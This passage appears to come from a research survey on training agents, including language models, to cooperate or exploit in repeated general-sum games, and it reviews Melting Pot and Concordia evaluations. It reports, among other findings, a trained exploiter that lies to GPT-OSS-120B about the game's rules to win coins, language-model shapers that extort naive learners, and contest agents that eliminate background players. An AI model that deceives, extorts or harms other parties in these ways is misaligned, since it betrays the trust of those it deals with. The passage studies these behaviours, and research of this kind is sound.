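where $y$ is the partner's actual strategy and $p$ is an imagined, less helpful one. The KL divergence makes large departures expensive for the imagined adversary, and a higher $\tau$ makes the agent more cautious. These agents coordinated more reliably with unfamiliar partners than IPPO agents did. But the divergence is infinite if $p$ uses an action that $y$ never takes, so this objective can't prepare an agent for a convention that its training partner never uses. RPG can, because its manipulators actively search for such conventions.

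Lauffer and colleagues did not test RPG with people. CoMeDi outperformed human partners in Sarkar and colleagues' user study, despite the sabotage that Lauffer and colleagues later found. This may be because the final agent learned by imitating how each convention played with its own copy, where sabotage doesn't occur. A later study with 73 people, *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026), compared CoMeDi with five other methods, none of which was RPG.

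The evidence is weakest for games where the players' interests conflict. STORM, Overcooked and Hanabi all give both players the same reward, and Lauffer and colleagues tested mixed interests only in small matrix games. In Chicken, their adversary always stayed on course, with or without RPG, and the victim learned to swerve. This satisfies the rationality requirement, because staying is a best response to swerving. The victim would not crash into a copy of itself, but like MetaStrategy, it yields to any opponent that always stays on course.

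## Training sequence models and language models against mixed pools of opponents

A simpler method than searching for useful training partners, as RPG does, is to draw opponents from a varied pool and let the agent work out during each game whom it is facing. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues at Google tried this in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026) with sequence models, neural networks that read events in order and can base each action on all the events so far. Each agent maximized only its own payoff and had no built-in model of how opponents learn, yet the agents learned to cooperate with each other in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma.

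### Half learners, half random players

Each game lasts 100 rounds. Mutual cooperation gives each player 1 and mutual defection gives each 0, while a lone defector gets 2 and the other player loses 1. These are the payoffs from the LOLA experiments with 2 added to each. A learning agent plays half its games against another learning agent and half against a memory-one player with five random probabilities. The agent isn't told which kind of opponent it has.

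Weis and colleagues tried two learning methods. The first was a standard one, A2C (advantage actor-critic). The network estimates its future reward at each point in the game, and training makes an action more likely if the resulting reward is higher than the estimate. Each agent treats its opponent as part of the environment, as a naive learner does.

The second method, predictive policy improvement or PPI, is new. Its network learns to predict the whole game, including the agent's own actions, the opponent's actions and the payoffs. It starts by learning from 200,000 games between random memory-one players. During play, the agent uses the network as a simulator: for each action it could take, it plays out the next 15 rounds several times and averages the payoffs. If $x$ is the history so far, $p(a \mid x)$ the network's prediction of the agent's own action and $\hat{Q}(x,a)$ the simulated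 payoff, the agent chooses action $a$ with probability

$$\pi(a \mid x) \propto p(a \mid x)\, e^{\beta \hat{Q}(x,a)}.$$

Diplodocus used a formula of the same form, but with a model of human play in place of the agent's own past behaviour. Weis and colleagues set the constant $\beta$, which controls how far the agent moves from its past behaviour, to 0.01, so each step is small. If the agent estimates that cooperating is worth 10 points more than defecting, an even chance of cooperating rises only to 52.5%. After 20,000 new games, the network trains again on all the games collected so far, and the improved behaviour becomes the starting point for the next step. They repeated this cycle 30 times.

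### From adaptation to extortion to cooperation

With both methods, the learning agents ended up cooperating with each other. Weis and colleagues attribute this to a chain of effects, and they tested each link separately.

Training against varied opponents teaches an agent to adapt within a game. After training only against random memory-one players, a PPI agent faced several specific strategies. It settled on the best response to each within the game's 100 rounds, although its network's weights did not change during play. Adapting only from what has happened so far in the game is called in-context learning.

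But an agent that adapts to its opponent can be extorted. The researchers froze the adaptive agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned to make the frozen one cooperate on unfair terms, much as M-FOS does with a naive learner. The PPI extorter earned about 0.9 per round, more than its victim but slightly less than the 1 it would get from mutual cooperation. In the same experiment with A2C agents, the extorter earned about 1.25 but behaved more irregularly, so it may have found a weakness specific to its victim rather than a general way to extort.

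Finally, two extorters push each other towards cooperation. Two fixed extortion strategies end in mutual defection, but players that can learn can escape this. If each returns the other's cooperation with probability 0.8, cooperating lowers a player's payoff by 1 in the current round and raises it by 1.6 on average in the next, so both gain by cooperating more. When Weis and colleagues trained two extorting PPI agents against each other, cooperation rose within each game as the agents adapted, and training then reinforced it from game to game. Pairs of A2C extorters also moved towards cooperation at first, but some runs later fell back into mutual defection.

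Two further experiments each removed part of the set-up, and both led to mutual defection. In one, the agents trained only with another learner, without random players. In the other, they trained with the full pool but were told at the start of each game whom they were facing, including the exact probabilities of any memory-one player. An agent that knows its opponent's identity doesn't need to infer anything from the play, and it can learn to treat other learners differently from the rest of the pool.

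These two results show that the agents' uncertainty about their opponents matters, but not that extortion is the reason. Some random players reciprocate, and an agent that has learned to cooperate with them might do the same with a learner that behaves similarly. Games from early in the mixed training are better evidence for the proposed chain, because both kinds of agent began these games by trying to extort the other learner, and cooperation increased later in the game.

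### The earlier version with separate naive learners

The idea that mutual extortion leads to cooperation comes from an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024). That paper used two separate kinds of agent. Naive learners see only the current game and update their strategies after every batch of games. Learning-aware agents remember a whole series of games, so they can observe how their opponents change, and update only when the series is over.

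Their training method, COALA-PG, addresses a problem of credit. A naive learner usually plays a batch of $B$ games at once and learns from their average. One action by its opponent therefore has only about $1/B$ of the influence on what it learns, but the lesson affects its play in all the later games. COALA-PG gives an action in game $b$ the credit

$$\frac{1}{B}\,(\text{payoff in the rest of game } b) \;+\; \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b'=1}^{B} (\text{payoff in all later games of series } b')$$

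and adds up the resulting updates over the whole batch. M-FOS gives the current game too much weight by comparison, so the benefit of teaching the opponent gets lost. In tests with the same network, agents trained with the M-FOS rule defected against naive learners from the start. COALA-PG agents first got the learners to cooperate and then exploited them towards the end of the series.

COALA-PG agents cooperated with each other when the pool also contained naive learners and they had to work out which kind of opponent they faced. They defected when the pool contained only learning-aware agents. These agents don't update during a series, so they never saw each other learn and couldn't discover that rewarding cooperation changes an opponent's behaviour. In the mixed pool, naive learners provide that experience, and other learning-aware agents make plain extortion unprofitable.

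Meulemans and colleagues use the same reasoning to explain why LOLA cooperates with its copies. LOLA models its opponent as a naive learner that starts from the other LOLA agent's current strategy. After a few simulated learning steps, this naive learner still resembles the real opponent, which is itself trying to extort, but after 20 steps it no longer does. Pairs of LOLA agents that looked 20 steps ahead earned little because each was trying to extort the other. The researchers confirmed this by training a new naive learner against one of these agents, and the agent forced the learner into unfair cooperation.

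COALA-PG was also tested in a larger game, CleanUp-lite. Two players collect apples, which grow faster when somebody cleans a nearby river, and either player can temporarily freeze the other by "zapping" them. COALA-PG agents got naive learners to do more of the cleaning and to zap less. The learners still earned more than they did against agents trained with the competing methods. Pairs of COALA-PG agents shared the cleaning more fairly and zapped each other less than pairs trained with those methods.

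Weis and colleagues removed the division into two kinds of agent. Each of their agents adapts quickly within a game, so others can extort it, and learns slowly over many games to extort others.

### How safe is an agent that others can extort?

Cooperation in both papers depends on agents that give in to pressure, but in the Prisoner's Dilemma this conflicts with safety less than it seems to. The security value is 0 with these payoffs, and an extorter has to leave its victim with slightly more than that, or the victim would do better by defecting. An agent that always found the best response could therefore be extortable and still be safe in Powers and Shoham's sense.

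Real agents only approximate the best response, and a skilled opponent can exploit the error. Naive learners earned less against M-FOS and DUOS than they could have guaranteed by defecting. Something similar may have happened to the frozen A2C agent. If its opponent earned 1.25 per round, the payoff table implies that the frozen agent got between -0.625 and 0.5. Weis and colleagues trained exploiters only against these frozen agents, so the exploitability of the finished agents from the mixed pool is unknown.

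The evidence also comes from a single two-action game, the Prisoner's Dilemma, where giving in to pressure means cooperating and both players benefit if both give in. In Chicken, a driver applies pressure by staying on course, and two drivers who both learn to do this crash, as M-FOS and SHAPER did when they met in the DUOS tournament. The same training might still work in Chicken if the agents learned to swerve in time, but results from the Prisoner's Dilemma don't show whether they would.

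### How language models play without special training

Weis and colleagues suggest that large language models could learn to cooperate in the same way, since they already learn from context and have trained on diverse text. Several studies have looked at how these models play before they are trained on games.

*Playing repeated games with large language models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4 and four other models, all now several generations old. The models played 144 kinds of two-action game against each other and themselves for ten rounds each, reading the rules and the history of play as text. GPT-4 did best overall, earning 85% of the most it could have earned if both players had acted in its favour. It got 99% in games where one outcome is best for both players, but only 80% in games like Bach or Stravinsky.

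In the Prisoner's Dilemma, GPT-4 started by cooperating but never cooperated again after the other player defected once. Akata and colleagues call this behavior unforgiving, and it persisted when they reworded the instructions. GPT-4 did resume cooperating when they told it that the other player sometimes makes mistakes. However, their three scripted opponents always cooperated, always defected, or defected once and then always cooperated. None of them retaliated, so constant defection was the best response to all three. We therefore can't tell from this test whether GPT-4 would have learned to cooperate with a tit-for-tat player.

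GPT-4's play in Bach or Stravinsky was clearly a mistake. Each player earned 10 for meeting at their favourite event and 7 for meeting at the other. Against a scripted player who alternated between the two, GPT-4 always chose its own favourite, which earns 5 per round on average, whereas following the pattern would have earned 8.5. GPT-4 had recognized the pattern, because from the fifth round on it correctly predicted the other player's next move when asked, but it didn't use the prediction to choose its own move. When the researchers made it state a prediction before each move, it began to alternate.

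Akata and colleagues then had 195 people play both games against GPT-4, with or without the prediction step. People and GPT-4 coordinated more often in Bach or Stravinsky when GPT-4 used the step, and the people scored higher. Mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma rose slightly, but people's scores did not change significantly in that game.

Newer models still differ in how much they cooperate. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) used a better range of opponents, 13 fixed strategies including tit-for-tat and grim trigger, and found that cooperation varies across providers and model generations. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), Falcon, Gemma and Qwen models cooperated almost always, far more than people did, while Phi cooperated least.

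*Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) tested self-play by having copies of a model play a single round without communicating, each knowing that the other player was a copy. In most kinds of two-player game, the copies earned more than they would in a Nash equilibrium. But copies of open-weight models earned less than the equilibrium payoff in Bach or Stravinsky and in games where the players have to choose different actions. Two identical players have no obvious way to decide which of them should yield, so knowing that the other player is a copy doesn't help much in these games.

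### Reinforcement learning makes language models greedy

In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, researchers at Mila, an AI institute in Montreal, trained Qwen, Llama and Gemma models on three such games. The models trained in self-play, with each copy maximizing its own payoff. The first game was the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, with the actions renamed A and B so that the models would be less likely to recognize it. In the second, two players divide hats, books and balls that are worth different amounts to each.

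The third game, Trust-and-Split, requires the players to communicate. Each player secretly receives rock, paper or scissors. Ten coins are then worth 10 points each to the player with the winning hand and 1 point each to the other. Each player sends one message, then both state at the same time how many coins they want. If they ask for more than ten in total, they get coins in proportion to their requests. They do best by being honest about their hands and giving all the coins to whoever values them more, which averages 50 points each per round. If both always ask for all ten coins, they average 27.5 points each.

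All the models, including those that had cooperated somewhat at the start, became greedy in all three games. In Trust-and-Split, they told each other the truth about their hands but still asked for every coin.

The researchers then trained a Qwen model with seven billion parameters using Advantage Alignment, the shaping method that teaches reciprocity. They tested the result against copies of itself, cooperators and defectors. In the item game, the cooperators and defectors were fixed rules. In Trust-and-Split, they were language models that had trained to maximize the total payoff or their own. These are the average payoffs per round, with the first-named player's payoff first:

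| Pairing | Item game | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|
| Two defectors | 82.5 each | 27.5 each |
| Two Advantage Alignment agents | 109.8 each | 41.6 each |
| Advantage Alignment and a cooperator | 134.0, 102.7 | 44.9, 37.1 |
| Advantage Alignment and a defector | 82.0, 86.5 | 26.2, 30.0 |
| Cooperator and defector | 68.3, 141.7 | 17.5, 50.6 |

A player can guarantee 82.5 in the item game and 27.5 in Trust-and-Split by always asking for everything. Against defectors, Advantage Alignment fell short of these security values by 0.5 in the item game and 1.3 in Trust-and-Split, so it was close to safe against the opponents tested. It also exploited unconditional cooperators to some extent, as an effective selfish agent should.

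A harder test was to train a new agent to exploit a fixed one. GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model that had not trained on these games, did badly. The exploiter learned to tell it that scissors beat rock and that it should therefore ask for fewer coins, and GPT-OSS-120B complied. The model was running with low reasoning effort and might have resisted with more. Against the Advantage Alignment agents, the exploiter found no better strategy than cooperating.

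The method is not fully reliable. Two of eight training runs ended in greedy play, and all three runs using the same settings on another model, Olmo 3, broke down and produced garbled text. The robustness results are also empirical, with no guarantee for opponents outside the tests.

One control experiment bears on Weis and colleagues' suggestion. The Advantage Alignment agents had trained partly against saved earlier versions of themselves. When the researchers kept this pool but removed the Advantage Alignment term, the agents became greedy in every run. So a language model's ability to learn from context and a pool of its own past versions were not enough to produce cooperation. Past versions of one agent may be too similar to each other, and the experiment did not include random players like those Weis and colleagues used.

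Two 2026 papers train language models against varied fixed opponents. *MAGE* uses tic-tac-toe and a small version of poker, and the agent has to identify its opponent's strategy over several games. *From Player to Master* uses poker and rock-paper-scissors and holds out some strategies for testing. But players can't gain by cooperating in these zero-sum games, so neither paper settles whether this training works in general-sum games.

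### A language model that shapes its opponent

Training can also make a language model better at exploiting others. Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, adapted M-FOS and SHAPER to language models. Their shaper reads the last round's actions and a count of how often each outcome has occurred over five games of 20 rounds. Its opponent, a naive learner, updates after each game, while the shaper updates only after all five. Both players started from Gemma 2 2B, a small model, and chose actions by producing a single letter. After training, they earned these average payoffs per round:

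| Game | Two naive learners | Shaper | Naive learner facing the shaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | About 0 each | 0.99 | -0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag Hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the naive learner could have guaranteed itself a payoff of 1 per round by defecting. During training, the shaper first cut its cooperation sharply, then held it steady to keep the learner cooperating, and finally lowered it slowly until the learner was cooperating and getting almost nothing in return. In Stag Hunt, by contrast, the shaper helped both players by leading the learner to hunt stag, which pairs of naive learners did in only one run out of ten.

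The researchers also tried to make the shaper benevolent in the Prisoner's Dilemma. When they changed its payoffs so that it valued mutual cooperation most, both players cooperated. When they instead rewarded it for the sum of both payoffs, the shaper cooperated and its opponent defected at equilibrium, because an agent rewarded for the total, however it is divided, has no incentive to resist exploitation.

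The shaper's opponents were all naive learners built on the same small model. They differed in how often they cooperated at first, and the shaper exploited them all about equally well. These results don't show how the shaper would do against a copy of itself or an opponent that retaliates.

### Varying a pool in strength and style

Random memory-one players provide plenty of variety in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but in a larger game a player that acts at random just plays badly. *An Open-Ended Learning Framework for Opponent Modeling* (Jing, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to generate opponents that differ in both strength and style.

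They start with a population of six agents. To increase strength, the agents play each other and learn from their own rewards, and after each round of training the strongest replaces the weakest. To increase variety, a second network, $q$, tries to guess which member of the population it is watching. If $h_t$ is what member $k$ has seen and done up to step $t$, and $R_t$ is its ordinary reward, the member maximizes the sum of

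$$\alpha R_t + \beta\left[\log q(k \mid h_t) - \log q(k \mid h_{t-1})\right],$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ weight the two aims. An action that raises the network's confidence in the right answer from 25% to 50% earns a bonus of $0.69\beta$. Members therefore gain by behaving in ways that set them apart.

After 25 rounds, this produces 150 opponents. Jing and colleagues rank them by how well each does against an opponent trained to beat it, and keep 30 evenly spaced along the ranking, so the final pool ranges from weak to strong.

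They tested the pool with five methods of training an agent, in a chasing game, in Overcooked, and in a foraging game where two players compete for apples but must work together to pick the larger ones. The test opponents were unfamiliar, and a new one took over every ten games without warning. Agents trained with the generated pool generally did better than agents trained with 30 handwritten opponents, with opponents from 30 self-play runs, or with pools that varied only in strength or only in style. Larger pools usually helped. *Generalized Intention Modeling in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise uses a diversity bonus when creating opponents for training and testing.

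Lauffer and colleagues' work on self-sabotage helps show a weakness in the style bonus. An agent can make itself recognizable by doing something pointless or harmful, and only the reward term discourages this. If $\beta$ is too large, the pool may fill with opponents that play unlike any sensible player.

Jing and colleagues point out another limit of the finished pool, that its opponents never learn. An agent trained with them may adapt well to fixed habits but have trouble with an opponent that is adapting too. Weis and colleagues' frozen agent had trained this way, against varied players that never changed, and the new agent learned to extort it. Their finished agents had also spent half their games with other learners. A generated pool could include learners too, but Jing and colleagues leave this to future work.

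## Melting Pot and Concordia, tests with unfamiliar opponents

Researchers who test their own agents usually choose the opponents too, as Powers and Shoham did in the GAMUT tournaments. A public test with fixed opponents makes methods easier to compare, and agents can't overfit to opponents that stay hidden until training ends. Melting Pot, from DeepMind, is such a test for agents that learn in general-sum games. Concordia applies the same idea to agents built on language models.

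### How Melting Pot works

*Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) presented 21 games and about 85 test scenarios. Researchers train a population of agents on a game for as long as they like. The test then places some of these agents in the same game with background players, or bots, that they have never met. The agents have already trained on the map and rules, so the test measures how well they perform with unfamiliar players.

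The trained agents outnumber the bots in resident mode and are outnumbered in visitor mode, where they may have to work out and follow the bots' conventions. In universalization mode, every player is a copy of one trained agent. The score averages only the trained agents' payoffs. The test draws each agent at random from the population, so a researcher can't give one agent a fixed role and rely on it being present.

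The bots are also trained with reinforcement learning. Designers decide how each bot should behave and reward it for behaving that way. For more complicated behaviour, a short program switches between several learned skills. The designers then watch each bot play 10 to 30 games and reject it if it doesn't behave as intended.

### One game and its strangers

Clean Up works like CleanUp-lite, the apple-picking game that Meulemans and colleagues used, but with seven players. Each apple earns 1 point, and none grow if the river gets too dirty. A player has to leave the orchard to clean the river, so each would rather have someone else do it.

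Leibo and colleagues used V-MPO, a general reinforcement learning method, to train some agents to maximize their own payoffs and others to maximize the group's average payoff. The last column shows the score of an exploiter, an agent trained directly on the test scenario to maximize its own payoff, as a rough estimate of what score was achievable.

| Players | V-MPO, own payoff | V-MPO, group payoff | Exploiter |
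|---|---|---|---|
| The seven agents that trained together | 0.0 | 188.6 | – |
| Three visitors, four bots that always clean | 280.5 | 354.5 | 722.6 |
| Four residents, three bots that never clean | 0.0 | 28.4 | 0.0 |
| Three visitors, four bots that alternate, cleaning first | 137.7 | 185.1 | 385.9 |
| Three visitors, four bots that alternate, eating first | 93.9 | 159.3 | 225.6 |
| Six residents, one bot that cleans if another player does | 65.8 | 250.5 | 160.3 |
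| Five residents, two bots that clean if two others do | 81.8 | 271.7 | 256.1 |
| Seven copies of one agent | 0.9 | 13.5 | – |

The selfish agents earned nothing in training because they didn't keep the river clean. They did better with most of the unfamiliar players, who cleaned it for them. But among the bots that always clean, they earned less than half as much as the exploiter, perhaps because they had found so few apples in training that they got little practice collecting them.

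The agents that shared their rewards did better in every row, but their score fell from 188.6 to 13.5 when all seven players were copies of one agent. They had probably divided up the work in training, so no single agent could do all of it. The drop was larger in a chemistry game, where agents trained with OPRE, a method designed for games with several players, averaged 237.9 in training and at least 138.6 in each scenario with bots, but only 1.5 with their own copies. Leibo and colleagues explain that some agents had learned specialized roles that relied on others behaving in a particular way. The scenarios with strangers did not reveal this weakness, which matters to a developer who plans to deploy many copies of one agent.

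### Training scores and rewards for the group

V-MPO had the best average score in 2021, followed by OPRE and A3C. The three did about equally well in games with mixed interests, and V-MPO's lead came from competitive games. A3C is closely related to the A2C method that Weis and colleagues used.

Training scores were often poor predictors of how agents would do with unfamiliar opponents. In Melting Pot's version of Bach or Stravinsky, A3C agents averaged 10.8 in training. A lone A3C agent earned 8.3 among bots that always chose Bach and 1.7 among bots that always chose Stravinsky. Exploiters earned 14.9 and 6.5, so much higher scores were possible in both cases.

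Rewarding agents for the group's payoff raised their training scores in several games but usually lowered their scores among strangers. These are the A3C results in an eight-player Prisoner's Dilemma, where players collect tokens for cooperation or defection before they meet:

| Players | Own payoff | Group payoff |
|---|---|---|
| The eight agents that trained together | 7.1 | 20.0 |
| Eight copies of one agent | 7.1 | 19.1 |
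| One visitor, seven bots that cooperate | 30.9 | 5.7 |
| Six residents, two bots that defect | 7.4 | 6.3 |
| One visitor, seven grim-trigger bots | 52.3 | 8.7 |

Prosocial agents, which shared their rewards, had practised only with other cooperators, so they did not learn to protect themselves from defectors or to take advantage of unconditional cooperators. Clean Up was an exception because, without shared rewards, nobody cleaned. Leibo and colleagues conclude that an agent needs to switch between selfish and prosocial behaviour depending on the situation. The main score does not include the bots' rewards, which were generally higher when they played with the prosocial agents.

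In the last row, the bots cooperate until a partner has defected on them twice, and then defect on everyone. The designers expected that the best strategy would probably be to cooperate until near the end, but the selfish agents, whose low training score suggests that they mostly defected, earned six times as much as the prosocial ones. The scenario was designed to reward reciprocity, but its rules may have rewarded defection instead. After each meeting, the player with the lower payoff has to leave for 200 of the game's 1,000 steps, so a defector who meets a cooperator stays in and can move on to the next one.

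### The larger version of 2022

*Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) expanded the collection to more than 50 games and 250 scenarios, including games where players have different roles. It also made some of Clean Up's reciprocating bots harder to satisfy. The new protocol describes only resident and visitor modes, so it no longer has a separate test for copies of one agent.

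The ranking of methods changed, with an improved A3C, renamed ACB, now first, ahead of V-MPO and OPRE. Agapiou and colleagues think this is mainly because ACB rescales rewards, which V-MPO already did in 2021 and A3C did not. The earlier ranking may therefore have reflected reward rescaling more than any difference in how the methods handle unfamiliar players. Prosocial agents again did worse on average but did best in several games, this time including the Prisoner's Dilemma and Stag Hunt.

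Agapiou and colleagues also warn about the scoring, which sets the worst agent in each scenario to 0 and the best to 1. In Coins, which is similar to the Coin Game, an agent that moved at random lost so many points that every trained agent seemed to do well, although none had learned to cooperate. In one cooking scenario, the random agent beat all the trained ones because it stayed out of the way while competent bots cooked.

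Some researchers use Melting Pot without testing their agents with unfamiliar players. *CoDreamer* (2024), a paper on agents that communicate, trained and tested its agents on four of the games but left out the test scenarios, so its good results show how well the agents play with their training partners.

### The 2023 contest

More than 600 people took part in a public contest based on four of the games: Clean Up, the Prisoner's Dilemma, a farming game and a game about dividing territory. As Trivedi, Khan and colleagues (2024) report in *Melting Pot Contest*, participants could study 22 public scenarios, and the organizers ranked the 23 finalists on 51 hidden ones. Eight teams beat the best earlier method.

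The winning entry used hand-written programs instead of learning. Its designers wrote one for each game, watched how it did and adjusted it. The programs could tell teammates from background players, avoid places where an opponent might zap them, and find the shortest route to their goals. Other leading entries used reinforcement learning. One gave its agents extra rewards tailored to each game, another trained a single network for all the players, and a third trained its agents to maximize their total reward.

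High-scoring teams were often bad for the background players, especially if the teams' agents followed handwritten rules. In one territory game, two agents from the same team eliminated the only background player and then shared the land. This was a good strategy under the contest's rules, because the background player's payoff did not count. The top two teams did very well in some games and very badly in others.

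Trivedi and colleagues had assumed that learning agents would not exploit the distinction between teammates and bots, but they had not accounted for handwritten programs. They suggest ranking teams separately on each game, using more varied scenarios, and measuring the effect on everyone's payoffs. They also found that the hidden scenarios may have been too similar to the public ones. In addition, teams had received scores on 12 of the 51 hidden scenarios during a practice phase and could revise their agents in response.

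Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the high score*, investigated which scenarios the leading teams had done well in. The organizers had labelled every scenario with the social abilities it was supposed to require, such as reciprocity or following a convention. Tešić and colleagues kept seven of these labels and fitted a model in which an entry's expected score is

$$\Lambda = \prod_{j=1}^{7} \lambda_j, \qquad \lambda_j = \begin{cases} \theta_j & \text{if the scenario requires ability } j \\ \rho & \text{if it does not.} \end{cases}$$

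Here $\theta_j$ is the entry's estimated level of ability $j$, and $\rho$ measures how well the entry does when an ability isn't needed. With $\rho$ at 0.9, for example, an entry's expected score is 0.48 in a scenario that requires none of the abilities. If the scenario requires one ability and the entry's level of that ability is 0.5, the expected score drops to 0.27.

The top entries had high values of $\rho$, while some lower-ranked entries had higher estimates for reciprocity and following conventions. Tešić and colleagues suggest that the leaders gained much of their advantage in scenarios where cooperation didn't help. But the model doesn't account for which game a scenario belongs to, so an entry that was simply good at a game with few labels would also get a high $\rho$. Some labels always occurred together, so they can't be distinguished with this data.

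### Concordia

In Concordia, agents describe what they want to do in ordinary language. Another program, the game master, uses a language model to decide what happens next and tells each agent what it observes. Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*, analysed a contest held in late 2024 that used five settings:

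- friends choosing a pub when they have different favourites and some pubs may be closed
- merchants haggling over the price of fruit
- workers deciding whether to strike for higher pay
- two villages negotiating an alliance against raiders
- contestants on a reality show who talk before playing the Prisoner's Dilemma, Chicken or Stag Hunt.

Participants submitted only the code around the language model. This code could store memories, do calculations and choose the model's prompts. All agents used the same model, Gemma 2 with nine billion parameters, so nobody could win by paying for a stronger one. Each agent also received a character whose life history the agent's designers had not seen. Twenty-five teams submitted final agents, and the organizers tested them in 14 hidden scenarios, again as residents and as visitors.

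The organizers chose situations where an agent usually has to cooperate to do well, so they could use its own payoff to measure cooperation. They based the background players on familiar human types, such as the naive altruist, the stubborn negotiator and the person who cooperates only if others do. They also included some uncooperative groups to check whether agents could protect themselves.

The agents averaged 0.426 on a scale from 0 (the lowest possible score) to 1 (the highest). In one scenario the average approached 0.9, but in most it was below 0.5. Only five agents did clearly better than the organizers' baseline, called the rational agent. Smith and colleagues found that agents scored 10 to 20 percentage points lower in scenarios that called for persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour. The best agents differed from the baseline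 mainly in their skill at persuasion.

These abilities are hard to separate from the effects of the settings. In the published labels, persuasion applies to every setting except haggling, coordination only to the pubs, and following conventions only to the reality show. Agents that seem bad at persuasion may just have found haggling easier than the other settings.

Agents also got distracted, lost track of their goals or made selfish choices, and the model sometimes produced irrelevant text. Several participants reported that their agents had scored much higher in the development phase, which suggests overfitting. The contest used a single small model from 2024, so the results are weak evidence of how today's much stronger language models would do.

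### New opponents, new ranking

After the first round, the five leading agents and the baseline played each other. The organizers rated them with the Elo system, best known from chess, which raises an agent's rating when it outscores others. On the usual scale, an agent with a 128-point lead should outscore its opponent about two times in three.

| Agent | First round: rating and rank of 26 | Final: rating and rank of 6 |
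|---|---|---|
| in2ai_megamind | 1588, 1st | 1433, 6th |
| fluffyagent | 1577, 2nd | 1538, 2nd |
| SSCT_super_agent | 1566, 3rd | 1476, 4th |
| taehun_cgcal | 1564, 4th | 1561, 1st |
| loss_aversion_agent | 1562, 5th | 1533, 3rd |
| Baseline | 1477, 16th | 1459, 5th |

The winner of the first round came last in the final, behind a baseline that had placed 16th in the first round. Ratings from the two rounds aren't comparable because they come from different groups of agents. Three other ways of combining the final results gave the same top three in the same order. The top five agents in the first round were only 26 points apart, so chance could have changed their order, but it is less likely to explain why the leader fell below the baseline. The first-round leader was apparently much better suited to the organizers' background players than to other contestants' agents.

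### What a score with strangers can establish

Low scores are often more informative than high ones. If an agent does badly with a sensible stranger in a scenario where an exploiter does well, the agent has a real weakness. The comparison with an exploiter is necessary because some scenarios are just hard. But exploiters can fail too. In the Clean Up scenario with three free riders, they earned nothing because they were selfish, while agents that shared their rewards earned a little.

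A high score shows only that an agent copes with the bots its testers thought of and could build. Leibo and colleagues had trouble building bots for a game where two players have to trust each other to guard the two entrances to an orchard, because no existing method reliably produced agents that did so. They therefore penalized bots for crossing an invisible line down the middle of the orchard, so that each stayed at its own entrance. These bots could test whether an agent knew how to treat a trustworthy partner, even though they did not understand trust themselves. Leibo and colleagues expect the tests to improve as better learning methods produce better bots, and they released Melting Pot publicly so that others can add scenarios.

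Averages can also hide a very bad result against particular opponents. In one territory game, A3C agents earned 186.4 as residents when a single aggressive bot joined them, but a lone A3C agent earned only 27.3 among eight aggressive bots. On Melting Pot's scale from 0 to 1, these results are 0.91 and 0.09, which average 0.5. An exploiter earned 273.4 in the second scenario, so the low score was avoidable. Leibo and colleagues published the result of every scenario, so readers can see such failures. Trivedi and colleagues propose ranking teams on each game, which would discourage specialists but would not reveal a bad result within a single game.

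If the 14 Concordia scenarios were a random sample of the situations an agent will face, an agent that did well in all of them could still fail in up to 19% of such situations, at the usual 95% confidence level. With 51 scenarios, as in the Melting Pot contest, the limit would be about 6%. The organizers chose their scenarios deliberately, so even these limits don't strictly apply.

Safety in Powers and Shoham's sense is a stronger requirement, because it covers every possible opponent, however rare. Melting Pot's bots are fixed before testing begins, so they can't search for an agent's weaknesses. Lee and colleagues' exploiters and Lauffer and colleagues' adversaries do search for them. A test could add such opponents after each agent is submitted, but agents would then be harder to compare because each would face different opponents.
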